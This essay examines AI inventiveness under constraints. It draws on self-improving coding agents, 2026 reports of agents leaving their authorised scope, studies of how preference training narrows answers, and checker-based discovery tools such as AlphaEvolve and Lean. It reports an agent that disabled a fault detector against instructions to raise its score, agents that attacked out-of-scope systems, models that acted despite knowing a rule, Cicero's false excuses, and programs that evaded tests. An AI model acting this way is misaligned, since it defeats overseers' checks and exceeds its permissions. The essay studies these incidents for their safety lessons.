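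1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own performance and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if the agent can still edit code.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

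The archive lets the search recover from bad steps. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a search that always built on its latest version did less well.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had invented better tools for editing part of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The best agent from SWE-bench also did twice as well as the original on Polyglot, which had not been used to evolve it. Gains from gaming one benchmark would probably not have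 carried over like this.

Other researchers have built on the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes reported running a tool, such as software tests, when it had not. They scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided this. In 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes to the original agent, but it did so by disabling the code that detected the fault, without correcting the fault itself. This broke an explicit instruction to leave that code alone, as well as the implied rule to fix the fault rather than hide it.

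Both agents came from the same archive and the same procedure, and anyone who chose between them by score alone would have kept the wrong one. The experiment was small, with one run and three test tasks per agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

### Limits on where an agent may go

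In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests.

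OpenAI disclosed four more incidents that autumn and rated two of them as critical, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. All four took place in June, but OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September, according to Financiarul's Romanian report, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The report counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). The state may not count incidents the way OpenAI does.

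None of these totals is a rate, because nobody has published how many times the agents ran without incident. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has given a rate for one of its own evaluations in the summer of 2026. Its agents had to attack simulated computer networks and had access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, the institute found agents taking actions outside the test, 19 actions in all. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

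Most runs went as intended, which counts against the idea that a capable agent will always break its limits when it can. But 10 of the 122 runs, about 8 per cent, included a violation. At that rate, a set of 50 independent runs has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. A company that runs thousands of agents should therefore expect violations even if it can trust most of the agents.

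The bounds of this evaluation were also partly unclear. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover how the agents could use the open internet. The institute thinks this may have contributed to the incident. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

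He may be right, but the agents still went outside their bounds. Their behaviour was the opposite of Move 37, which was surprising but within the rules.

### Does it happen more as systems become more able?

The best evidence that it does comes from a comparison the institute published in September 2026. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute tested it and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulation, again with OpenAI's filters switched off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the models for such an attack, and the targets were out of scope. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

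The gap is large, but the number of completed attacks depends on both how inclined a model is to attack and how able it is to succeed. If both models had attempted an attack in 30 runs out of 100, and Astra had succeeded in 29 of those and Sol in 6, the results would look almost the same as the real ones, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. The abler model does more damage either way, but the count alone can't show whether ability makes a system more inclined to leave its bounds.

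Other tests had different results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, cites a test by OpenAI in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers another set of British tests, in which models had to find hidden strings of text in simulated systems by an intended route. The institute counted shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions as cheating.

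| Test | What counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| British comparison, simulated | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target | Sol 6.3%, Astra 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorised target | Sol 48%, Astra 0% |
| British tests with hidden strings | Cheating | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Sol 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| British evaluation with internet access | Any action outside the test | Sol 3% (1 run in 35), Claude Mythos 5 21% (9 in 43) |

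The cheating rates of the three OpenAI models show no upward trend. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, the differences between the rates could easily be due to chance.

Sol's rate ranges from 3 to 48 per cent across the rows. The rate evidently depends at least as much on the test as on the model, so a comparison between models means little unless they took the same test. Even then, the ranking can change from one test to another, as Astra looks far worse than Sol in the first row and far better in the second. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid violations like those in the company's own test, and this restraint may not have carried over to a different situation. This explanation would fit the recombination argument, but it is a guess, because the two tests differed in many other ways.

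Even a very simple system can get around a bound. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with simple programs that copied themselves. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, but the programs evolved to do their speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by comparing each program with its whole line of ancestors while it ran.

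Random change and selection found the gap in Ofria's test after enough attempts, even though no program in the experiment understood anything. A more capable agent can presumably find such gaps in fewer attempts and do more after getting through them, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that it looks for them more often.

### Invention or persistence?

The elbow walk and the forced grip were real inventions. Many of the violations by language-model agents are less inventive. Any programmer whose job keeps timing out knows she could raise the limit, and disabling a fault detector is an equally obvious way to stop its alerts.

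Some cases required no ingenuity. Mint reports that a technology reviewer's Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had set the agent's permission to "Always" but thought it would still ask him before accepting an offer.

Behaviour that looks cunning can have a simple explanation. Meta's agent Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its designers trained it to send only messages that matched its real plans. When it was about to betray someone, a filter rejected every honest message as bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise, falsely, for not having seen the other player's message in time. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero had presumably picked up this excuse from human players,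 who often use it after a silence.

The British institute attributes the out-of-scope behaviour in its tests to persistence, IT Brief UK reports. The agent kept pursuing the objective it had been set and explored other routes to it. Training may encourage this. In one of OpenAI's June incidents, another AI model grading the work marked some answers as correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Financiarul, suspects that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because graders missed the cheating and rewarded it. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is correct, an agent with no inventiveness would also learn to cheat.

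The June incidents also fit the recombination argument rather badly. That argument predicts violations in forms that the system's training has not taught it to avoid, such as overtime disguised as a second shift. In several of these cases, the model questioned in its notes whether the action was permitted or ethical, or showed that it knew of the prohibition, and went ahead anyway. Such notes are an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but taken at face value, they show that the system recognised the rule and gave it too little weight.

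Inventiveness still matters because it helps a persistent agent find both permitted and forbidden routes. The AI Scientist would have needed more skill to speed up its code than to change the time limit, and fixing the language model's fault was harder than disabling the detector. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the real goal. A more inventive system might therefore cheat less on tasks it can solve honestly, but it might also find more effective ways to cheat on the rest.

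The most dangerous tasks would then be those with no permitted solution, or none that the agent can find. An agent rewarded only for finishing gains nothing by reporting that it is stuck. Designers could also reward honest reports of failure, which would reduce the incentive to break a rule without making the agent less inventive. They would have to set this reward carefully, since an agent that gets too much for giving up will stop looking for difficult solutions.

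## Do constraints make a system less creative?

Fusion researchers lost little or nothing when they barred their controller from using certain magnetic coils, but other limits may do more harm. Most research on how limits affect creativity concerns people, but some evidence now comes from language models. Training them to give answers that people like also makes their answers more alike.

### People working within limits

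Managers have often assumed that creative people need as few restrictions as possible. In *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019) compared this assumption with the results of 145 studies, mostly from leading management journals. They divide constraints into three kinds. Input constraints limit the time, money, people or materials available. Process constraints prescribe how people must work, and output constraints specify what the result must contain or achieve.

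The studies conflict. Some found that companies with money to spare file more patents, while another found that spare resources made organisations explore less. Scientists were more creative with more autonomy, yet brainstorming groups produced more ideas when they followed clear rules, such as holding back criticism. European limits on carbon emissions led to more patents. Product requirements made designers less likely to propose only the most obvious design, but this helped creativity only when they had enough time to look for alternatives.

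Acar and colleagues explain the conflict with an inverted U, in which moderate constraint increases creativity and heavy constraint reduces it. A cook with a full pantry may make her usual roast. With only six ingredients she has to think of something else, and with only one she can't do much.

The evidence for this inverted U is uneven. Several studies measured the curve for time pressure and spare resources, but for output constraints, which most resemble the bounds people set on AI systems, the evidence comes only from case studies of engineers and research teams. An inverted U can also fit almost any result, since a study that finds harm may have looked at heavy constraint and one that finds a benefit may have looked at moderate constraint. Researchers can use it to make a firm prediction only if they can say in advance where the peak is. Acar and colleagues do expect the peak to come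 at a lower level of constraint for radical innovations than for small improvements, so tightening limits would start to hurt radical projects first.

A later meta-analysis, *(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022), combined 111 published and unpublished studies and found that constraints and creativity were positively related overall. This average doesn't show how much constraint is too much. One of the researchers, Medeiros, has since argued that the field pays too much attention to the direct effect of constraints and too little to how people perceive them. Acar and colleagues similarly argue that people who see a limit as a challenge try harder, while those who see it as an attempt to control them lose interest.

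There is little reason to expect a program with a fixed objective to resent a constraint, but another effect that constraints have on people is more likely to carry over to AI systems. People tend to reuse familiar solutions because remembering takes less effort than searching, and a constraint that rules out the familiar solution forces them to search. Language models learn to produce likely text, so they should have the same tendency, and constraints of this kind might help them too.

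A limit chosen for safety may not rule out any familiar solution. A packaging designer who is told to avoid plastic has to abandon her usual design and may come up with a better one. If she is told that the package must not explode, she can keep her usual design, because it already meets that requirement. The research on people therefore gives no general reason to think that safety limits increase creativity, though it does count against the assumption that every limit reduces it.

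### Does creativity depend on constraint?

Some writers go further and argue that creativity is impossible without constraint. In *Integrated Constraints in Creativity*, the psychologist Tromp (2023) includes constraints in her definition of creativity. The fullest recent argument for this view in AI is an essay by the mathematician Jeremy Budd and the interviewer Tim Scarfe, which Scarfe's outlet published.

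In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) compare creative work to a jigsaw puzzle in which people discover the pieces and the picture together. Each new piece has to fit the others, so someone who ignores the fit produces noise. They quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who told them that people can say an unlimited number of new things and be understood because they share a rigid inborn capacity for language. They also quote Boden, who wrote that constraints map out a territory that people can explore and perhaps transform.

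Budd and Scarfe's evidence from AI is that language models do better when something outside the model narrows the task. A model may invent a reference when writing a bibliography, yet identify it as false when asked to check only that reference. Programmers get better code from a model when tests and compilers reject its mistakes. Budd and Scarfe think these outside constraints make up for understanding that the model lacks.

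The argument is convincing for rules that define an activity, such as the rules of chess, without which there would be no chess moves. Many limits on AI systems don't define the task in this way. A program could design equally good bridges with or without permission to send emails. The argument therefore shows that creativity is compatible with strict limits, but not that adding another limit will help. The programming example is also about quality more than novelty, since a test can reject broken code without making the working code more original.

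Elsewhere in the essay, however, Budd and Scarfe adopt the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's view that fixed goals hold creativity back, because the steps towards a great discovery often look nothing like the discovery itself. They give the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. They add that people who follow someone else's objectives explore that person's search space instead of their own, which they consider, on average, the worst way to be creative.

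Together, these claims suggest that setting limits on an inventive system may reduce its creativity only a little, while steering it toward a goal reduces it a lot. The distinction would matter to designers, but there is little evidence for it. YouTube is a success story, and nobody counts the aimless projects that failed.

Budd and Scarfe's better evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring, much as Karl Sims's users did. One lineage led to a skull, though the people who chose its early ancestors weren't aiming for one. Changing single values in the network that generated it could open the mouth or make an eye wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the finished skull, the picture was almost identical, but the network had no such tidy internal structure. They concede that the comparison is not quite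 fair, because a network that has to produce only one picture can memorise it.

### How training on preferences narrows the answers

A language model starts as a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. Its developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

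In a standard version of the method, the ideal result of training is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability of an answer y before training, q(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its score. The number β controls how close the trained model must stay to the original, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model can complete "Time is…" with four metaphors, all equally good. If they all get the same score, training leaves their probabilities unchanged. But suppose that people slightly prefer what sounds familiar, so the score includes a bonus of α log p(y), which is higher for likelier answers. The formula then becomes

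q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

If α is twice β, training cubes each probability before rescaling.

| Metaphor | Before training | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| a river | 40% | 0.0640 | 70% |
| a thief | 25% | 0.0156 | 17% |
| a weaver | 20% | 0.0080 | 9% |
| a glacier | 15% | 0.0034 | 4% |

Before training, the glacier metaphor was a little over a third as likely as the river, and now it is about one-nineteenth as likely. All four metaphors are still possible, but someone who asks only once or twice will probably see only the river.

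Some narrowing is welcome, because a base model may answer a question with another question or wander off the subject. Narrowing becomes a problem when it reduces the variety among equally good answers.

An early experiment, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), compared models trained with RLHF with models that had only learned to imitate example answers, using summarisation and instruction-following tasks. RLHF helped the models handle unfamiliar kinds of input but made their outputs considerably less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, likewise describes its results as skewed towards the more likely answers.

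*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base models with their aligned versions on tasks in which predictability is a handicap: generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and writing poetry. The aligned models chose the number 7 too often and became almost fully predictable in some positions in the games. Their poems tended to be pleasant at the expense of originality. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

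Each pair of models shares the same initial training, so the web text they learned from cannot explain the difference. But developers usually combine several kinds of later training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind was responsible.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Models from different companies also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness.

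Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. For 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers drawn at random from the whole collection.

Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though models from the same company are more likely to produce similar text.

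In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduce the original study's central measurement but dispute its meaning. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. Answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result.

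Schaeffer and colleagues object that random pairs are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a rough length, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. They therefore took answers from the original study and measured the similarity between those that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. To identify different ideas, they used a language model that read the texts and, separately, grouped the embeddings.

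| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, with a sampling method meant to add variety | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Two different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, can therefore score above 0.8. Still, pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the sameness is real.

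The best-known example in the original study was a map of metaphors about time, which seemed to show one group about rivers and another about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from newer models, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The description of two groups was wrong, but the answers still varied little. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example overstates the general lack of variety.

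These studies lack a comparison with people. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so again if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Without a reliable human sample, these studies can show that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people.

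Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims in one version of their paper than in the passages quoted in the re-evaluation. There, they describe the two groups only as visually prominent regions of a flattened map, and they call the random pairs a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Research on people suggests that a limit helps creativity when it rules out the obvious answer. Schaeffer and colleagues in effect tried this on language models. In one prompt, they told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce, then choose another approach. In another, they asked it to write as a poet known for startling images and to avoid clichés.

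With these two prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the share it could not classify rose from 20 per cent to around 40 per cent. The effective number of ideas, a measure that gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose from 3.34 to just under 4, which could easily be due to chance. The prompts clearly made the answers more varied as measured by the embeddings, but this may be largely because the language varied more. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the answers were any good.

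*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to raters' preference for the familiar, and proposes a different kind of prompt based on that explanation. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar, and the paper finds this bias in the data that developers use for preference training. The formula with the familiarity bonus comes from its analysis.

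Their remedy needs no retraining:

1. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each.
2. The model writes out a small distribution of jokes.
3. The user, or a program, picks one from the list at random.

The idea is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stale joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly did, and more capable models gained more. The diversity measure again relied on embeddings, so Schaeffer's doubts about counting ideas apply here too.

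If a prompt can restore variety, preference training has mostly changed how likely a model is to produce certain answers, rather than whether it can produce them. In the example of the four metaphors, the glacier remained at 4 per cent. The loss of creativity is therefore partly reversible. This also raises a safety concern, because harmful answers that training has made rare may remain too, and a prompt that elicits unlikely answers might bring them back.

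Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether their method reduced factual accuracy or safety, and report that it did not. This is encouraging for chatbots that should refuse harmful requests, but it does not show that the method is safe for agents, which can exceed their permissions during a harmless task.

### Is safety training to blame?

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, often in the same process that teaches them to be helpful and pleasant. The evidence does not support blaming safety training for the sameness of their answers, although the shared process makes it easy to do so.

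Kirk and colleagues found less variety in summaries, a task in which a model seldom has anything to refuse. A preference for familiar text would narrow the answers even if every request were harmless. Jiang and colleagues found another possible cause in the automatic scorers that developers use in training. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item, and found that the scorers agreed less with people when people thought the answers were about equally good. If a scorer consistently ranks one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer.

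Other explanations don't involve preferences. Models may learn from the same web pages, or from text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to determine it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of refusal training. Researchers could do so by training four copies of one base model to follow instructions. The first would get no other training, the second would also learn to refuse dangerous requests, the third would also learn to satisfy raters, and the fourth would learn to do both. If the second copy gave less original answers than the first to *harmless* requests, refusal training alone would have reduced originality. Until somebody runs such a test, the claim that refusals make models less original in general is a guess.

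Refusals limit creative work more obviously in certain fields. A toxicologist who wants a new antidote may need to discuss how a poison works, and a model that refuses the whole subject cannot help her. The refusal blocks one set of ideas without making the model's other output less varied, and designers can reduce the problem by specifying more precisely what the model should refuse.

### Variety is not invention

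Most of these measurements concern metaphors, poems, jokes and advice, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could invent a better battery. A similarity score also doesn't measure whether an idea is good. A model that proposed fifty different batteries, none of which worked, would score as more diverse than one that proposed the same excellent battery fifty times, even though an engineer would prefer the second model.

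Variety can still matter a lot to an inventor who tests many candidates. Suppose each design a model proposes has a 2 per cent chance of working. If fifty designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the model proposes the same design fifty times, the chance stays at 2 per cent, even if the wording changes each time. A measure based on embeddings might still score the reworded versions as more varied.

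To measure how preference training affects a model's inventiveness, researchers would have to give a base model and its trained version the same technical problems and the same number of attempts, build or simulate the designs, and count how many different working designs each model produced. The trained model might produce more, because fewer of its attempts would be nonsense.

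## Can invention be made safe by checking its results?

An engineer who asks a model for fifty battery designs can tolerate forty-nine useless ones if she can quickly find the one that works. Many inventive systems work this way. A generator proposes candidates with few restrictions, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each one. The filter that limits a chess program to legal moves is a simple checker. If a checker could catch every flaw that matters, nobody would need to restrict the generator, and the system would keep all its good ideas, including the strange ones.

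### Programs that evolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, pairs a language model with a scoring program. Its best-known discovery concerns a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card in Set has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different in every feature. The largest collection of cards with no such trio has 20 cards. Mathematicians ask how large the collection can be when the cards have more features. For eight features the record was 496 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512.

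The language model wrote short Python functions that build a collection of cards, rather than picking the cards itself. The scoring program ran each function, rejected any collection that contained a trio, and counted the cards in each of the others. A wrong or bizarre function wasted only a little computing time.

AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, does the same with whole programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*:

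1. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any proposed program a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt, along with any expert advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program for a fixed time and scores the result.
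5. The system adds the best new programs to its archive and starts another round.

The archive is designed to keep some variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system can divide the programs into separate populations or use MAP-Elites, the algorithm that found the robot's elbow walk.

FunSearch evolved at most 20 lines of code and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals, because it uses stronger language models and gives them more feedback.

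The users often had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer instead of building one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. These search programs can be hard to understand, but the checker tests only the answers they find.

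### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev's team, which included the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The team reported every problem it tried, including the failures, so its results are better evidence than a list of successes.

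One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number, and let any line that leaves the cube on one side re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a way to build one with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the cube has 125 points and 31 directions, and 53 points are enough. For p = 13, 697 points out of 2,197 are enough. The best earlier result had the same two main terms plus an unspecified amount that grows with p, so the improvement is small.

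This is typical of what Georgiev and colleagues found. They think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that mathematicians could have reached with enough time and effort, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. In Boden's terms, its creativity is more exploratory than transformational.

The users could also steer AlphaEvolve. On a related problem about grids of q × q points, it had to find a set of a certain kind that left out as many points as possible. Without hints, it found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. When the team told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, it soon found much smaller sets and eventually one that left out about that many. For q = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of 92,000. Bad advice would have wasted time but could not have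 made a wrong answer pass, because the evaluator scores only the answer.

### Loopholes in the checker

AlphaEvolve also found answers that scored well without solving the problem. Tao's blog describes one problem that asks for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the checker counted unequal distances as equal. Tao recommends that checkers use exact arithmetic, or assume the worst wherever a measurement is uncertain.

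In another loophole, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the checker tested only a sample of points, so the function could dip below zero between them.

The checker could close this loophole by allowing for the largest possible drop between samples. Suppose the function cannot rise or fall by more than 10 units per unit of distance, and the checker samples it every 0.001 units. Every point is then within 0.0005 of a sample, so the function can be at most 0.005 lower than at the nearest sample. If the checker requires a value above 0.005 at every sample, any function that passes is positive everywhere. The checker will also reject some valid functions that come very close to zero. Sampling ten times as often reduces the margin to 0.0005, so with more computing the checker can accept most of the valid functions it would have rejected.

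How a checker scores attempts also matters. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the team could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching pairs. They had more success with a score based on the distances between cylinders, which improves as an arrangement gets closer to the goal. If a checker recognises only finished answers, its scores can't guide the search towards one, so the search may miss inventions that the checker would have accepted.

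Writing a good checker can therefore take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, since writing a first version of a checker is quicker than finding out what it left out.

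### Checking proofs by computer

AlphaEvolve's evaluator tested the Kakeya construction on many primes, but there are infinitely many more. A proof covers all of them, although long proofs often contain mistakes and few people have time to read them.

A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. In Lean, the best-known one in current AI work, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof in a formal language. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Whether a proof passes depends only on whether it is valid, not on who wrote it or how strange or conventional the argument is. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Lean only has to check a proof that it is given.

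This makes formal proof the best case for combining free invention with strict checking. The team used three AI systems in sequence for the three-dimensional Kakeya construction. AlphaEvolve found it, Deep Think worked out a proof and a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They did the same in five dimensions. If they had accepted only formal proofs, they would have lost both results, at least until the tools improved.

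### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The tools improved quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An AI model produced the arguments, and OpenAI staff helped write them up and formalise them. An author can write "sorry" in a Lean file in place of a missing step, and Lean will still check the rest. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten proofs contain no such gaps.

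On 6 October, OpenAI released far more work from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had formal proofs in Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI estimated that about half the results lacked full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may be based on slightly different counts.

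OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on that argument. The company revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the sign error. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so the argument cannot have had a complete formal proof.

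Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have held back more than half of the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, though he worries about serious errors in the ones without Lean proofs. So requiring Lean verification would have delayed many good results to stop a few bad ones. This trade-off is usually acceptable in mathematics, because a proof can wait until somebody has formalised it.

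At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawals. It is less clear how many of the other results mathematicians have confirmed. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field shortly after the release. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, and said mathematicians would need time to accept the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the abstracts overwhelming. Lean can save people most of the time they would spend looking for errors, but they still have to work out which results matter and why.

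Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model fails or on what kinds of problems.

### A valid proof of something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intend. A careless definition can make a theorem trivially true. Any claim about all even primes greater than two is true, for instance, because there are none.

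Such a mismatch arose in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop its solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The result probably holds, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

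A dispute over a later result is more serious. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang-Mills theory, part of a problem in mathematical physics that has a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the model proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless other methods establish further properties. In a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the critic adds that the physicists reviewing the proof mainly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in the text.

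The critic is openly hostile to OpenAI, and others may judge the result more kindly. But the objection is about what the theorem means, which Lean cannot check, so the announcement could be misleading even if the proof is correct.

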